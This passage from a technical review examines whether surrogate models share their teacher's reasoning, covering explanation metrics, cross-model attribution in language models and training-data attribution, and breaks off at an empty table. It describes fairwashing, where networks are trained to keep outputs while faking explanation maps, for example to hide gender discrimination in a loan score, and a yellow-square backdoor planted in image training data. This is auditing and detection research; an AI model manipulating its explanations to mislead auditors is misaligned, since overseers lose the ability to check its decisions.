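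The same objection applies to GPEX. Each output of a good ten-class teacher is high for one class and low for the other nine, so part of the correlation comes from both models recognising the classes. This could also contribute to the weaker result on dogs and wolves, where the teacher is only 80.5% accurate. Its outputs probably form less distinct clusters, which raise the correlation less. However, Akbarnejad and colleagues also publish scatter plots for the other three datasets, and the points stray only slightly from the line at intermediate values, which is evidence that the match is not due only to both models being accurate.

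Tau does not remove the problem completely, since two unrelated models in the thought experiment still have a tau of 0.5. That figure does not carry over to ResNet18, where the values are probabilities of the correct class. The ResNet18 results do not include a tau between the teacher and a separately trained network. That comparison would serve the same purpose as the second student of Stanton and colleagues, and without it we can't tell how much of the 0.776 is specific to this teacher.

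### Agreement depends on the inputs

Each of these scores applies only to the kind of input used to compute it, so agreement on training images can overstate agreement on new ones. When Stanton and colleagues distilled one ResNet-56 into another with 50,000 extra synthetic images, the student matched 95% of the teacher's labels on its training images but fewer than 80% on test images.

Agreement on test images can be similarly misleading if users later apply the surrogate to unusual inputs. Engel and colleagues trained small networks to tell handwritten 7s from 1s and built surrogates from the networks' tangent kernels, this time using support vector machines, another type of classifier. They then altered the images slightly in ways designed to cause errors. The surrogates made many more errors than the networks on these images, so they often disagreed with their teachers.

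## Can a surrogate match the teacher's outputs and still reason differently?

A surrogate can give the same answer as the teacher on every image anyone has collected and still base that answer on different evidence. A two-pixel example is enough to prove this.

### Two models that read different pixels

Suppose every image has two pixels, with brightnesses $x_1$ and $x_2$ from 0 to 1, and the two are equal in all the data. The teacher's score for "horse" is the brightness of the first pixel, $T(x)=x_1$, and the surrogate's is the brightness of the second, $S(x)=x_2$. Both models answer "horse" when the score is above 0.5.

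When both pixels are 0.9, both models give a score of 0.9. The models also agree on every other image in the data, so the agreement rate is 1. Collecting more images of the same kind would not reveal a difference between the models, because the two pixels in each image would be equal too.

Each pixel map is faithful to its own model, but the two maps highlight different pixels. The teacher's score has gradient (1, 0) and the surrogate's has gradient (0, 1), so their cosine similarity is 0.

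Only an image with unequal pixels reveals the difference. For (0.9, 0.2), the teacher answers "horse" and the surrogate does not. If each pixel has 256 brightness levels, there are 65,536 possible images, and only 256 of them have equal pixels. A researcher could test all 256, find complete agreement, and still not know whether the models agree on the other 65,280. Similarly, if a horse and a watermark always appear together in photographs, testing on those photographs can't show whether the teacher and the surrogate rely on the same one.

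Many other models also match this teacher. Take any number $\lambda$ and the score

$$x_1+\lambda(x_1-x_2)$$

The bracket is zero whenever the pixels are equal, so the score matches the teacher's. The gradient, used here as the importance map, is $(1+\lambda,\,-\lambda)$. Setting $\lambda=-1$ gives the surrogate above, $\lambda=-0.5$ gives a model that averages the two pixels, and $\lambda=999$ gives the map (1000, −999). The data determine only the sum of the two importance values, which is always 1.

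### Why matching outputs leave explanations open

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, prove a general version of this result. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The data lie on a smooth surface with $d$ dimensions inside an input space with $D$ dimensions, and $d$ is much smaller than $D$. Researchers commonly assume this of photographs, since most random settings of the pixels look like noise.
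- The classifier's gradient is bounded.
- The explainer is the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, or a simple form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network.

Under these conditions, for any target explanation, there is a second classifier that gives exactly the same outputs on the whole surface and has an explanation close to the target. If all importance values lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean squared error between the target explanation and the actual one is at most $d/D$.

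In the proof, the outputs on the data fix the gradient only in the $d$ directions along the surface, because a small step in those directions leads from one realistic image to another. A step in any of the other $D-d$ directions leads to an input that never occurs, so the gradient there can take any value. The squared error is at most 1 in each fixed direction and 0 in each free one, so it averages at most $d/D$. If images with 3,072 pixel values varied in only 30 independent ways, the error would be below 0.01.

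The theorem shows that such a classifier exists, but not that a given network design can represent it or that training would find it. Anders and colleagues therefore also trained networks on handwritten digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10 to match an original network's outputs while producing a pixel map in the shape of the number 42. The maps resembled the target closely, with a structural similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. Accuracy changed by about 0.2%, and the mean squared difference between the two networks' output probabilities was around 0.001. Both results held on test images. Judged by output agreement alone, the manipulated network would be an excellent surrogate, even though its explanation map for every image would show a 42.

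Their example is a bank that wants to hide discrimination. The bank's loan score is 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. The bank adds a third input, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 × income. It then adds a term to the score that is always zero, 1000 × (0.4 × income − taxes). For a man with a scaled income of 1, gradient times input originally assigns 0.9 to gender and 0.1 to income. After the change, it assigns 0.9 to gender, 400.1 to income and −400 to taxes. The total is still 1.0, but gender now looks irrelevant.

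Anders and colleagues propose projecting the explanation onto the data surface to remove the part that the data do not constrain. They estimate the surface from an image's nearest neighbours in the training set or with a second network. For CIFAR-10 this took about 48 hours on four GPUs. The projected maps of the original and manipulated networks looked alike, and they were much harder to manipulate, even when a network was trained to manipulate them.

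This remedy protects against a dishonest bank, but it is unsuitable for comparing a surrogate with its teacher. In the two-pixel example, projection turns both (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (0.5, 0.5), so the maps agree perfectly although the models use different pixels. Anders and colleagues prove that projected gradient maps always agree when the outputs match on the whole surface, so in that case their agreement is no further evidence that the models reason alike.

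Unprojected maps have the opposite problem because they include the part of the gradient that the training data doesn't constrain. Anders and colleagues point out that training leaves this part essentially to chance, so two models trained without manipulation can have different gradient maps through accidents that never affect their answers on real images. A low agreement score is evidence that the models would respond differently to some altered input, but they may never be given that input.

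A more direct test is to make the same change to both models' inputs and compare how their outputs change. If an auditor changes an applicant's gender but not their finances, the bank's score changes by 1.8 with either version of the model, so the auditor can see the effect of gender even when the explanation has been manipulated.

### Comparing top features and counterfactuals

Shapley values apply this idea to each input feature. They measure how much the score changes when the model receives the feature's true value instead of a background value such as the average, and they average this change over all combinations of the other features. For a model $f$ with a set $\mathcal{F}$ of $F$ features, the value of feature $i$ is

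$$\phi_i=\sum_{A\subseteq\mathcal{F}\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|A|!\,(F-|A|-1)!}{F!}\Big(f(A\cup\{i\})-f(A)\Big)$$

Here $f(A)$ is the score when only the features in $A$ have their true values. For an image with both pixels at 0.9 and a background value of 0.5, filling in the first pixel raises the teacher's score from 0.5 to 0.9. Filling in the second has no effect, so the teacher's Shapley values are 0.4 and 0. The surrogate's are 0 and 0.4. The calculation reveals the difference because it creates images with unequal pixels.

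Messalas, Kanellopoulos and Makris (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability with Shapley Values*, combined Shapley values with surrogates because exact Shapley values can be computed efficiently only for models built from decision trees. Since a surrogate's explanations are approximate and not always trustworthy, they introduced a measure called top-$j$ similarity. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, define it as the share of one model's top $j$ features, by absolute Shapley value, that are also in the other model's top $j$, averaged over all inputs.

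The result depends heavily on $j$. In the two-pixel example, the top-1 similarity is 0 and the top-2 similarity is 1, because with $j=2$ each list must include a pixel that its model ignores. Taking absolute values also discards the direction of an effect, so a feature that raises the teacher's score and lowers the surrogate's counts as shared. To address the dependence on $j$, Poiret and colleagues also use a cosine similarity that gives less weight to unimportant features, whose order may be random.

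Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, test the surrogate's explanation as a recipe for changing the teacher's decision. Their surrogates are local linear models, each of which imitates a classifier $f$ near one input $x$. They find the closest input $x'$ at which the surrogate $g$ predicts a score of exactly 0.5, the boundary between the two classes. They then give $x'$ to the original classifier and compute

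$$\text{Prescriptivity}=\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{|f(x')-g(x')|}{0.5}\Big)$$

In one case from Amparore and colleagues, a neural network gave a fictional 49-year-old smoker a heart-risk score of 0.81. The surrogate's counterfactual changed three features, including systolic blood pressure from 235 to 125.5, and the network's score fell to about 0.49, a prescriptivity of 0.98. Dembinsky and colleagues describe the method as comparing counterfactuals from both models, but Amparore and colleagues generate only one, from the surrogate, and test it on the original network. This is a stricter test than checking whether two counterfactuals look similar, because it measures how the original network responds to the changes.

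Amparore and colleagues chose the heart-risk case because it worked well. On a dataset about drug use, they tested explanations from LIME, which fits a linear model to randomly altered copies of the input, and from SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. Both gave good recipes for linear and logistic classifiers, but poor ones for neural networks, support vector machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers, however many features the explanation included. For one person in that dataset, the SHAP surrogate gave the better recipe even though it matched the classifier much less well on nearby points (0.375, against 0.762 for LIME). How well a local surrogate matches the classifier's outputs is therefore also a poor guide to whether its explanation works.

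In the two-pixel example, prescriptivity detects one surrogate that reasons differently from the teacher but misses another. To bring an image with both pixels at 0.9 to the boundary, the surrogate's recipe is to dim the second pixel to 0.5. The teacher still gives 0.9, so prescriptivity is only 0.2. A surrogate that averages the pixels would dim both to 0.5. Because this recipe changes both pixels equally, the teacher also gives 0.5 and prescriptivity is a perfect 1, even though this surrogate gives half its weight to a pixel that the teacher ignores.

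### Eleven language models under the same deletions

The largest test of this kind uses language models. Many are available only through an interface that returns outputs, so researchers study open models and hope that the findings carry over. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured how well findings carry over between eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, all released in 2024 or 2025. None was trained as a surrogate for another, but the researchers treated each as a possible stand-in for the rest, which gives 55 pairs.

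Chlenski and colleagues' main task was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions, each with a passage that contains the evidence. The output is the log-odds, which is the log probability of "true" minus the log probability of "false". They deleted one sentence at a time from the prompt and recorded the change in the log-odds, which they call the sentence's attribution. If a model gives "true" a probability of 0.9 and "false" 0.1, the log-odds are 2.20. If deleting a sentence changes these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the log-odds fall to 0.41 and the attribution is 1.79.

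Across 55 pairs of models, the median squared Pearson correlation ($r^2$) was 0.72 between the two models' outputs (log-odds) and 0.45 between their attributions. Outputs agreed more than attributions in every pair. The correlation between attributions ranged from 0.03 to 0.83, with the highest value for two versions of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. With other tasks included, outputs agreed more in 360 of 385 comparisons. Deleting single words instead of sentences from BoolQ prompts lowered the median for attributions to 0.17.

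These figures suggest that models often agree on the answer but not on the reasons. However, the comparison changes when the true answer is held fixed:

| BoolQ prompts | Outputs (median $r^2$) | Attributions (median $r^2$) | Pairs with higher output agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 of 55 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 of 55 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 of 55 |
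| "True", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 of 55 |
| "False", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 of 55 |

The cause is that two clusters of outputs, here the log-odds of true and of false statements, are enough to produce a high correlation. Engel and colleagues rejected Pearson correlation for the same reason. An attribution is the difference between two log-odds for the same question, so most of this effect cancels out. Chlenski and colleagues conclude that the two measures are not on a common scale. They also treat the last two rows only as a diagnostic, because keeping prompts that both models get right restricts the log-odds to one side of zero, and a narrower range tends to lower a correlation.

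The gap between 0.72 and 0.45 is therefore weak evidence that models differ more in their reasons than in their answers. The 0.45 is informative by itself, because Chlenski and colleagues measured upper and lower limits for it. Repeated runs of the same model put the upper limit for any pair at 0.91 or higher, so random variation in the outputs explains almost none of the disagreement. For the lower limit, they shuffled one model's attributions among sentences with the same role and position in prompts where the correct answer and both models' answers were the same. Agreement fell to 0.175, almost all of it from deleting the question itself. For sentences in the passage, agreement was 0.404 before shuffling and 0.017 after. The models share reasons that depend on the sentences' content, but a large part of each model's response to deletions is specific to that model.

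Replacing the instructions at the start of the prompt gave a similar result on another task, which asks whether one statement follows from another. Under ten alternative sets of instructions, the average $r^2$ between the models' log-odds was 0.48, but the $r^2$ between the changes the new instructions caused was 0.09.

#### Attention patterns

Attention weights determine how much a language model draws on each earlier word as it processes a text, and people often read them as a record of which words are important to the model's output. Chlenski and colleagues found a median $r^2$ of 0.90 between the average attention patterns of the five open models whose weights they could inspect. However, one model's attention explained only 0.2% of the variation in another's attributions.

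Part of this failure is unavoidable, because attention is never negative and so cannot show whether a sentence favours "true" or "false". But even for the size of the effect, ignoring its direction, attention explained only 20% of the variation over the whole prompt and 12–14% for passage sentences. This is far below what the strong agreement between attention patterns would suggest, so two models can attend to the same sentences but use them differently.

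#### When an open model can explain a closed one

The results vary widely between prompts, which the averages don't show. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence in a passage most influenced GPT-4o. They ranked the prompts by how strongly Qwen's own answer depended on a single sentence. In the top third, Qwen picked GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the other prompts. For the same top third, random guessing would be right 29% of the time, and choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question would be right 63% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the prompts where the two models relied on the same sentence.

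The method worked mainly for questions whose answer is "true", which a passage usually states in one sentence. A "false" answer often depends on what the passage leaves out, and deleting sentences cannot reveal that. The method also worked poorly for mistakes that Qwen did not share. When a closed model answered wrongly and Qwen made the same mistake, they had the same top sentence on 66–80% of the top third of prompts, depending on the closed model. When Qwen answered correctly, that share fell to 40–49%.

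Output agreement is still useful for choosing between surrogates. Across the 55 pairs, the rank correlation between output agreement and attribution agreement was 0.94, so pairs with more similar outputs usually had more similar attributions. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) reports that surrogates for computer simulations also tended to have more similar Shapley explanations when their predictions were more similar. These results concern the ranking of models, so the best available surrogate may still disagree with its target about many individual decisions.

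#### Limits of the experiment

All the tasks had a fixed set of answers, whereas people mostly use language models to write open-ended text. Deleting a sentence can also produce a passage unlike anything the models normally read, which may affect them in ways unrelated to the missing evidence. And when two sentences state the same fact, deleting either one may change nothing, so deletion can miss evidence the model relies on.

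Missing data are also a problem, because the closed models' interfaces return only the 19 most likely first words. When a model is nearly certain of one answer, the probability of the other is often missing. Chlenski and colleagues left these cases out, which removed about a quarter of the sentences for a typical pair that included GPT-4.1. When they filled the gaps with extreme values, the median attribution agreement between open models and models they reached through an interface fell from 0.40 to 0.17. They consider the lower figure an artefact, since the filled-in values accounted for 81% of the variation for GPT-4.1. But the higher figure may not hold for the sentences they left out, on which the closed models were most confident.

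### What remains if two models agree on every input

If a surrogate matched the teacher's output on every possible input, including images with altered pixels and passages with missing sentences, it is hard to see how their reasoning could still differ. Shapley values, deletions and counterfactuals depend only on outputs, so they would be identical for both models. Gradients with respect to the input would also be identical, because they measure how fast the output changes between neighbouring inputs. In the two-pixel example, the second pixel could not affect the output of a surrogate that matched the teacher on all 65,536 images.

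This argument is correct about behaviour, but the models could still compute their outputs differently. One program can add up the whole numbers from 1 to $n$ one at a time, while another multiplies $n$ by $n+1$ and halves the result. Their outputs agree for every $n$, so testing them would not reveal that only the first program uses a running total. Similarly, two networks can compute the same function with different internal features. Explainers that depend on those features, such as Grad-CAM, may give different maps for the two networks.

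Whether a difference in reasoning matters depends on the claim being made. The claim that the teacher would stop answering "horse" if the watermark disappeared is about behaviour, so a surrogate that responds to that change as the teacher does is good evidence for it, whatever the surrogate computes internally. But even complete agreement in behaviour would not establish that a particular group of units in the teacher detects watermarks, because that is a claim about internal computation. Similarly, Chlenski and colleagues recommend deletions for claims about which parts of the input matter, but caution against relying on them for claims about circuits, the groups of components that carry out a computation. In the attention results, similar internal patterns did not imply similar behaviour either.

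Even a 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so researchers can't test every input and have to choose which alterations to try. The useful ones separate features that always occur together in the data, such as the horse and the watermark. Realistic alterations, like a photograph of a horse with no watermark, are also better than artificial ones, because they show whether the surrogate matches the teacher on cases that people will meet. If the models disagree only when a grey square covers part of the image, the cause may be how each one responds to grey squares.

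### Agreement with the teacher is not accuracy on the task

Even a surrogate that reasons exactly as its teacher does may be a poor guide to the world, because the teacher can be wrong. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, demonstrates the difference with linear surrogates of networks that predict numbers. The measure of agreement is the share of the variation in the network's predictions that the surrogate reproduces:

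$$\lambda(f)=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

For a network that predicts medical insurance costs, the surrogate scored 0.92. The network explained 87% of the variation in actual costs, and a linear model fitted directly to those costs explained 78%. The surrogate, which was the linear model that best approximated the network, explained only 67%.

Eshbaugh attributes this to the parts of the network's function that a linear model cannot capture, which explains why the surrogate is less accurate than the network but not why it is less accurate than another linear model. The surrogate must also have copied some of the network's errors. If both linear models were fitted by least squares to the data used for scoring, the 11-point gap would be exactly the part of the network's error that is linear in the inputs.

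In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network to predict California house prices in districts in the middle 80% of incomes, then tested it on the richest 10%. On the dataset's price scale, the surrogate's typical error was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle group but 0.086 smaller in the richest group, because the network's predictions had become much worse. Agreement between surrogate and network was about 0.65 in both groups, so the agreement score did not reflect this change.

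## Do surrogate and teacher rely on the same training examples?

If a surrogate matched its teacher's output on every possible image, any change to an image would affect both outputs equally. Their example-based explanations could still differ, because these explain a prediction by training examples rather than by parts of the input. Before comparing such explanations, a researcher has to define what it means for a prediction to rely on a training example.

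### Similar examples and influential examples

A training example can help explain a prediction because it is similar to the new input, meaning that the model represents the two in nearly the same way. The horses' heads that GPEX returned are similar in this sense. An example can also help explain a prediction because it is influential, meaning that the model would have predicted something else if it had been trained without that example.

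Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) show in *TRAK* that the training examples most similar to an input can differ from those that most influence the network's output. They trained a network to match photographs with captions, then retrained it without 400 of the training pairs (less than 0.5% of the data) and measured how much the similarity between a given photograph and its caption fell. It fell by 0.11 when they removed the 400 pairs most similar to the given one, and by 0.36 when they removed the 400 that their method, TRAK, ranked as most influential. In one case, TRAK gave the most similar training pair a negative score, which means that training on it weakened the match.

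They found the same with a language model that had learned facts from short texts. Removing the texts that state a fact lowered the model's accuracy on questions about it by 12%, while removing the texts TRAK selected lowered it by 34%. One explanation they suggest is that a model can learn to call a person from Korea "Korean" from a text about Bulgarians. A surrogate that returned the text about Korea would give a sensible explanation but might miss the text the original model learned from.

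### Where the teacher's examples come from

The simplest way to find similar examples is to run all the training data through the teacher, store the activations of its layers, and look up the stored examples closest to a new input. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) replaced the final classifier of several text networks with a vote among the 75 nearest training examples at each layer. Accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points on five tasks. The neighbours are the reason for the new model's predictions, because their labels decide them, but they may not be the reason for the original network's predictions. Similar accuracy does not even show that the two models make the same predictions.

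Representer points combine similarity with a weight for each training example. As Akbarnejad and colleagues explain, this method breaks the teacher's score for a new input $x$ into a weighted sum over the training examples $x_i$:

$$g(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,k(x,x_i)$$

The kernel $k$ compares the teacher's activations just before its final layer, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of training example $i$. Each example contributes its similarity times its weight to the score, so the most similar example does not always contribute the most. For instance, an example with similarity 0.4 and weight 3 contributes 1.2, while one with similarity 0.9 and weight 0.5 contributes only 0.45.

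Influence functions estimate influence without retraining. They calculate how an output $f$ would change if a training example $z_i$ counted slightly more during training:

$$I(z_i)=-\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i)$$

$\nabla L(z_i)$ is the gradient of the loss on that example with respect to the model's parameters. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the total training loss, and its inverse converts $\nabla L(z_i)$ into a change in the parameters. The gradient $\nabla f$ converts this parameter change into a change in the output.

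Suppose a model outputs its only parameter, and training makes that parameter the average of the values 0, 0 and 3. The output is 1, and the influence of the value 3 is 2. Removing the 3 lowers its weight from 1/3 to 0, so the influence function predicts that the output will fall by 2 × 1/3, or about 0.67, to 0.33. It actually falls to 0. This error shrinks as the training set grows, but Park and colleagues note that influence functions can also perform poorly on deep networks, where the loss has a more complicated shape.

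### Identical outputs, different examples

Even if a surrogate matches the teacher perfectly, that match may not determine which training examples the surrogate relies on. Suppose each input is a pair of numbers and the kernel is the inner product. The training points are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with target values 1, 1 and 2. The function $x_1+x_2$ fits all three.

This function equals the similarity to the third point, (1, 1), because $(x_1,x_2)\cdot(1,1)=x_1+x_2$. It also equals the sum of the similarities to the first two points, (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are $x_1$ and $x_2$. One surrogate could therefore put weight only on the third point, and another could put weight only on the first two. Their outputs would be identical for every input, even though they rely on entirely different training examples.

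The weights $a$, $a$ and $1-a$ give the same function for any number $a$. Minimising the sum of squared weights gives 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, while minimising the sum of their absolute values puts all the weight on the third point. The explanation therefore depends on a detail of the fitting that has no effect on the outputs.

Measuring influence by removing a point gives yet another answer. Any two of the three points determine the function, so retraining without one of them would not change the model. By this measure, no single example is influential, although every surrogate of this kind gives weight to at least one.

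Real surrogates have much more freedom in their weights. GPEX's kernel reduces each image to 20 numbers, so with 50,000 stored images there are at least 49,980 independent ways to change the weights without changing any output. GPEX avoids this choice in its displays by ranking images by similarity alone, but the kernel is not unique either. In the example above, a kernel that counts the first coordinate four times as heavily can also produce $x_1+x_2$, with weights of 1/4, 1 and 0. For the input (0.6, 0.8), the original kernel gives a similarity of 0.8 to (0, 1) and 0.6 to (1, 0). The new kernel reverses the order, giving 0.8 to (0, 1) and 2.4 to (1, 0).

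### Overlap and rank correlation

The most direct way to measure agreement is to take the top $k$ training examples from each model and compute the share they have in common. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, did this for four language models fine-tuned on the same data. They used influence functions to rank the training examples by their effect on one behaviour, declining to answer unanswerable questions, and compared the 1,600 most helpful examples (2.5% of the data) for each model. OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B, two sizes of the same design, shared 41.5% of their most helpful examples and 49.5% of their most harmful ones, compared with about 2.5% expected for two random selections.

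The sign of the influence matters too. Between 12.5% and 15.2% of the most harmful examples for another model, Gemma3-4B, were among the most helpful for each of the other three. If Luo and colleagues had ranked examples only by the size of their influence, these would have counted as agreement.

Overlap can also be too strict. If the training set contains two nearly identical photographs of a horse and each model ranks a different one first, the overlap between their top examples is zero. Grouping related examples before comparing them reduces this problem. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) studied models trained on synthetic tables and grouped the training tasks by the process that generated them. Grouping raised the stability of influence functions between training runs from 0.85 to 0.91, and that of three other methods by 0.02 to 0.06. Interchangeable examples therefore accounted for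 only part of the instability.

Rank correlation over the whole training set avoids choosing $k$, but it gives much of its weight to examples that hardly matter. Suppose the teacher's scores for six examples are 9, 8, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the surrogate's are 9, 8, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Both models give the two important examples the same scores, but the rank correlation is only 0.43. This problem is much worse in a training set of 50,000 images, most of which have almost no effect on a given prediction.

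Both measures require applying the same attribution method to the surrogate and the teacher. Park and colleagues compared several attribution methods, which score training examples by their importance, with datamodels. The datamodel method trains thousands of networks on random parts of the training set, then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which examples were included. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation with the datamodel scores was 0.26 for TRAK, 0.03 for influence functions and 0.00 for TracIn, which compares gradients. Random scores gave −0.03. The methods were all applied to the same type of network and the same data. If a researcher used TracIn for the surrogate and datamodels for the teacher, the two would seem unrelated even if they were the same network.

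Using the same method on both networks is not always enough for a fair comparison. *f-INE* (2025) measures the Jaccard overlap between the examples a method selects in repeated training runs, and reports that current methods are very sensitive to the random seed. Luo and colleagues also warn against comparing the sizes of influence scores from different networks, because each network has its own gradients and matrix $H$. Comparing the ranks of the surrogate's and teacher's scores is safer.

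### The linear datamodeling score

Overlap and rank correlation compare two sets of scores without checking whether either is right. Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS) to test an attribution against what happens after retraining. For an input $z$ and attribution scores $\tau_i$, one for each training example, it is

$$\mathrm{LDS}=\rho\Big(\big\{f(z;\theta(S_j))\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i\big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big)$$

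Here $S_1,\dots,S_m$ are random subsets of the training data, $f(z;\theta(S_j))$ is the output of a network trained on subset $S_j$, and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. Park and colleagues drew 100 subsets, each with half the training data. They trained five networks on each subset and averaged their outputs. They then added up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset, computed the rank correlation, and averaged it over 2,000 test inputs.

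Suppose four training images A, B, C and D have scores of 3, 1, 0.5 and −2:

| Subset | Sum of scores | Output after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 4 | 0.9 |
| A, C | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| B, C | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| A, D | 1 | 0.6 |
| B, D | −1 | 0.2 |
| C, D | −1.5 | 0.3 |

The sums put the subsets in the right order except for the last two, so the LDS is 0.94.

The same calculation can compare a surrogate with its teacher, using scores from the surrogate and retrained outputs from the teacher. A high LDS would mean the surrogate's scores correctly predict how the teacher depends on its training data. This resembles the prescriptivity test, in which a recipe from the surrogate has to work on the original model.

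Actual scores are far lower than in this example, even when a method explains the same type of network that the researchers retrain:

| Data | TRAK | Datamodels | Influence functions | TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.271 | 0.199 | 0.037 | 0.056 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 0.416 | 0.344 | 0.114 | 0.077 |
| ImageNet | 0.188 | 0.145 | 0.037 | 0.008 |

Datamodels can outperform TRAK, but only with far more computation. The datamodels in this table already required 5,000 to 30,000 trained networks, while TRAK used 10 to 100.

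#### Noise from retraining

Attribution methods are only partly to blame for the low scores. Networks trained on the same subset give different outputs because training is random, and Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that this pulls the LDS towards zero. Let $\lambda$ be the variance that comes from retraining noise divided by the variance that comes from the choice of subset. If a researcher averages $R$ networks per subset, a true Pearson correlation of $\rho$ becomes

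$$\rho_R=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, Vary and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ at 3.43. With five networks per subset, a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as 0.31, and with one network it would appear as 0.19. For a language model on QNLI, $\lambda$ was 0.19, so the same true correlation would appear as 0.39 with five networks. Part of the difference between CIFAR-10 and QNLI in the table above is therefore probably due to noise.

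The remedy is to estimate the noise from the differences between networks trained on the same subset, then subtract it. Two networks per subset are enough. With this method, Vary and colleagues reproduced the standard five-network score with two to five times fewer retrainings.

Using few subsets also lowers the score on average. Their formula for this bias implies that a weak correlation comes out about 20% too low with four subsets and 1% too low with 100. After correcting for the bias, they needed only 32 subsets to match the accuracy of 96 without the correction.

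The LDS describes the average result of many training runs, while the teacher is the result of one, and no correction changes this. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) argues that attribution should predict how the whole distribution of outputs across training runs depends on the data. That approach suits a question about a training procedure better than one about a particular teacher, because an image that is influential on average may have made no difference in the run that produced the teacher.

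#### Examples that matter only together

The LDS assumes that the effect of a group of examples is the sum of their individual effects. Suppose a network needs to see at least one side view and one front view of a horse to recognise a new horse. Images A and B are side views, and C and D are front views. Of the six pairs, the network succeeds with the four that contain one of each view and fails with A and B or with C and D. All four images are equally useful, so they get the same score and every pair has the same sum. The sums therefore can't predict when the network will fail, although a rule that took the views into account could do so perfectly.

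*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) measured how much accuracy can be lost by reducing a non-linear model to individual scores and adding them up. On a task with eight groups of training data, the model's direct predictions had a rank correlation of 0.738 with the results of retraining, while the summed scores had a correlation of only 0.386. A low LDS may therefore mean that the surrogate is wrong about the teacher's training data, or that a sum of individual scores cannot capture what the surrogate gets right.

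### Do attributions carry over between models?

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) ran the closest experiment to an LDS test of a surrogate. They computed TRAK scores on small image networks and tested them against the outputs of a much larger one after retraining. On ImageNet, the large network's own scores had an LDS of 0.21, and scores from networks up to 1,000 times smaller had an LDS of at least 0.19. On CIFAR-10, the LDS fell substantially only when the small network was more than 1,000 times smaller.

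The small and large networks could rely on quite different examples and still produce these figures. Two sets of predictions that have correlations of 0.19 and 0.21 with the same outcome can have any correlation with each other from −0.92 to 1. Khaddaj and colleagues do show that, for the inputs they display, the most helpful and most harmful images largely overlap across model sizes, but they caution that better attribution methods might behave differently.

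They also trained language models of different sizes on ten collections of text and compared how the choice of text affected each model's test loss, without using attribution methods. Losses usually rose and fell together for a model with 57 million parameters and one with 760 million, although the small one used 175 times less computation. This was true even on some tests where the small model did no better than guessing, so a poor match in accuracy does not rule out a similar dependence on training data. However, agreement varied by task. On individual questions, it was high for most of the HellaSwag benchmark and lower for SQuAD.

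Luo and colleagues tested whether one model's list of influential examples is useful for changing another model. Deleting the listed examples or doubling their weight had unstable effects that were sometimes in the wrong direction and no better than those of doing the same to random examples. Rewriting the answers in the listed examples worked much better. When they replaced the answers with refusals, the smallest model declined 43–49% of unanswerable questions, compared with 35% before and 39% after the same change to random examples. This model's lists also generally beat random selection for choosing which answers to rewrite in the other three models' training data. The lists therefore contain information that carries over between models, but they are not a reliable guide to the effect of removing the examples.

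The models in both studies learned directly from the training data. Surrogates usually learn from the teacher as well, which complicates what it means to remove an example. If a researcher removes a photograph from a student's training set but keeps the teacher fixed, the teacher's probabilities for other images can still pass on what the teacher learned from that photograph. To remove the photograph's influence completely, the researcher would have to retrain the teacher without it and then distil a new student.

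The same is true of kernels computed from the teacher. In the surrogate built by Engel and colleagues, the contribution of training image $x_i$ to the score for class $c$ is

$$A(x,x_i)^c=W_{c,i}\,\kappa(x,x_i)+\frac{b_c}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of training images. The contributions of all the images add up exactly to the surrogate's score. But subtracting one of them does not show what the teacher would do without that image, because the image also helped to set the teacher's parameters, and the kernel depends on those parameters.

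### Tracing poisoned images

An explanation is easier to check when the researcher has planted the cause. Engel and colleagues put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and changed the labels of those images to a single target class. A 21-layer network trained on this data learned to give the target label to any image with a yellow square. For each test image, with and without a square, they used each kernel to find the five most similar training images. They flagged the test image as poisoned if at least three of the five were poisoned.

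Precision is the share of flagged images that really were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned images that the method flagged. The last three columns compare each surrogate's outputs with the network's:

| Kernel | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Tau, clean images | Tau, poisoned images | Accuracy gap, poisoned images (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
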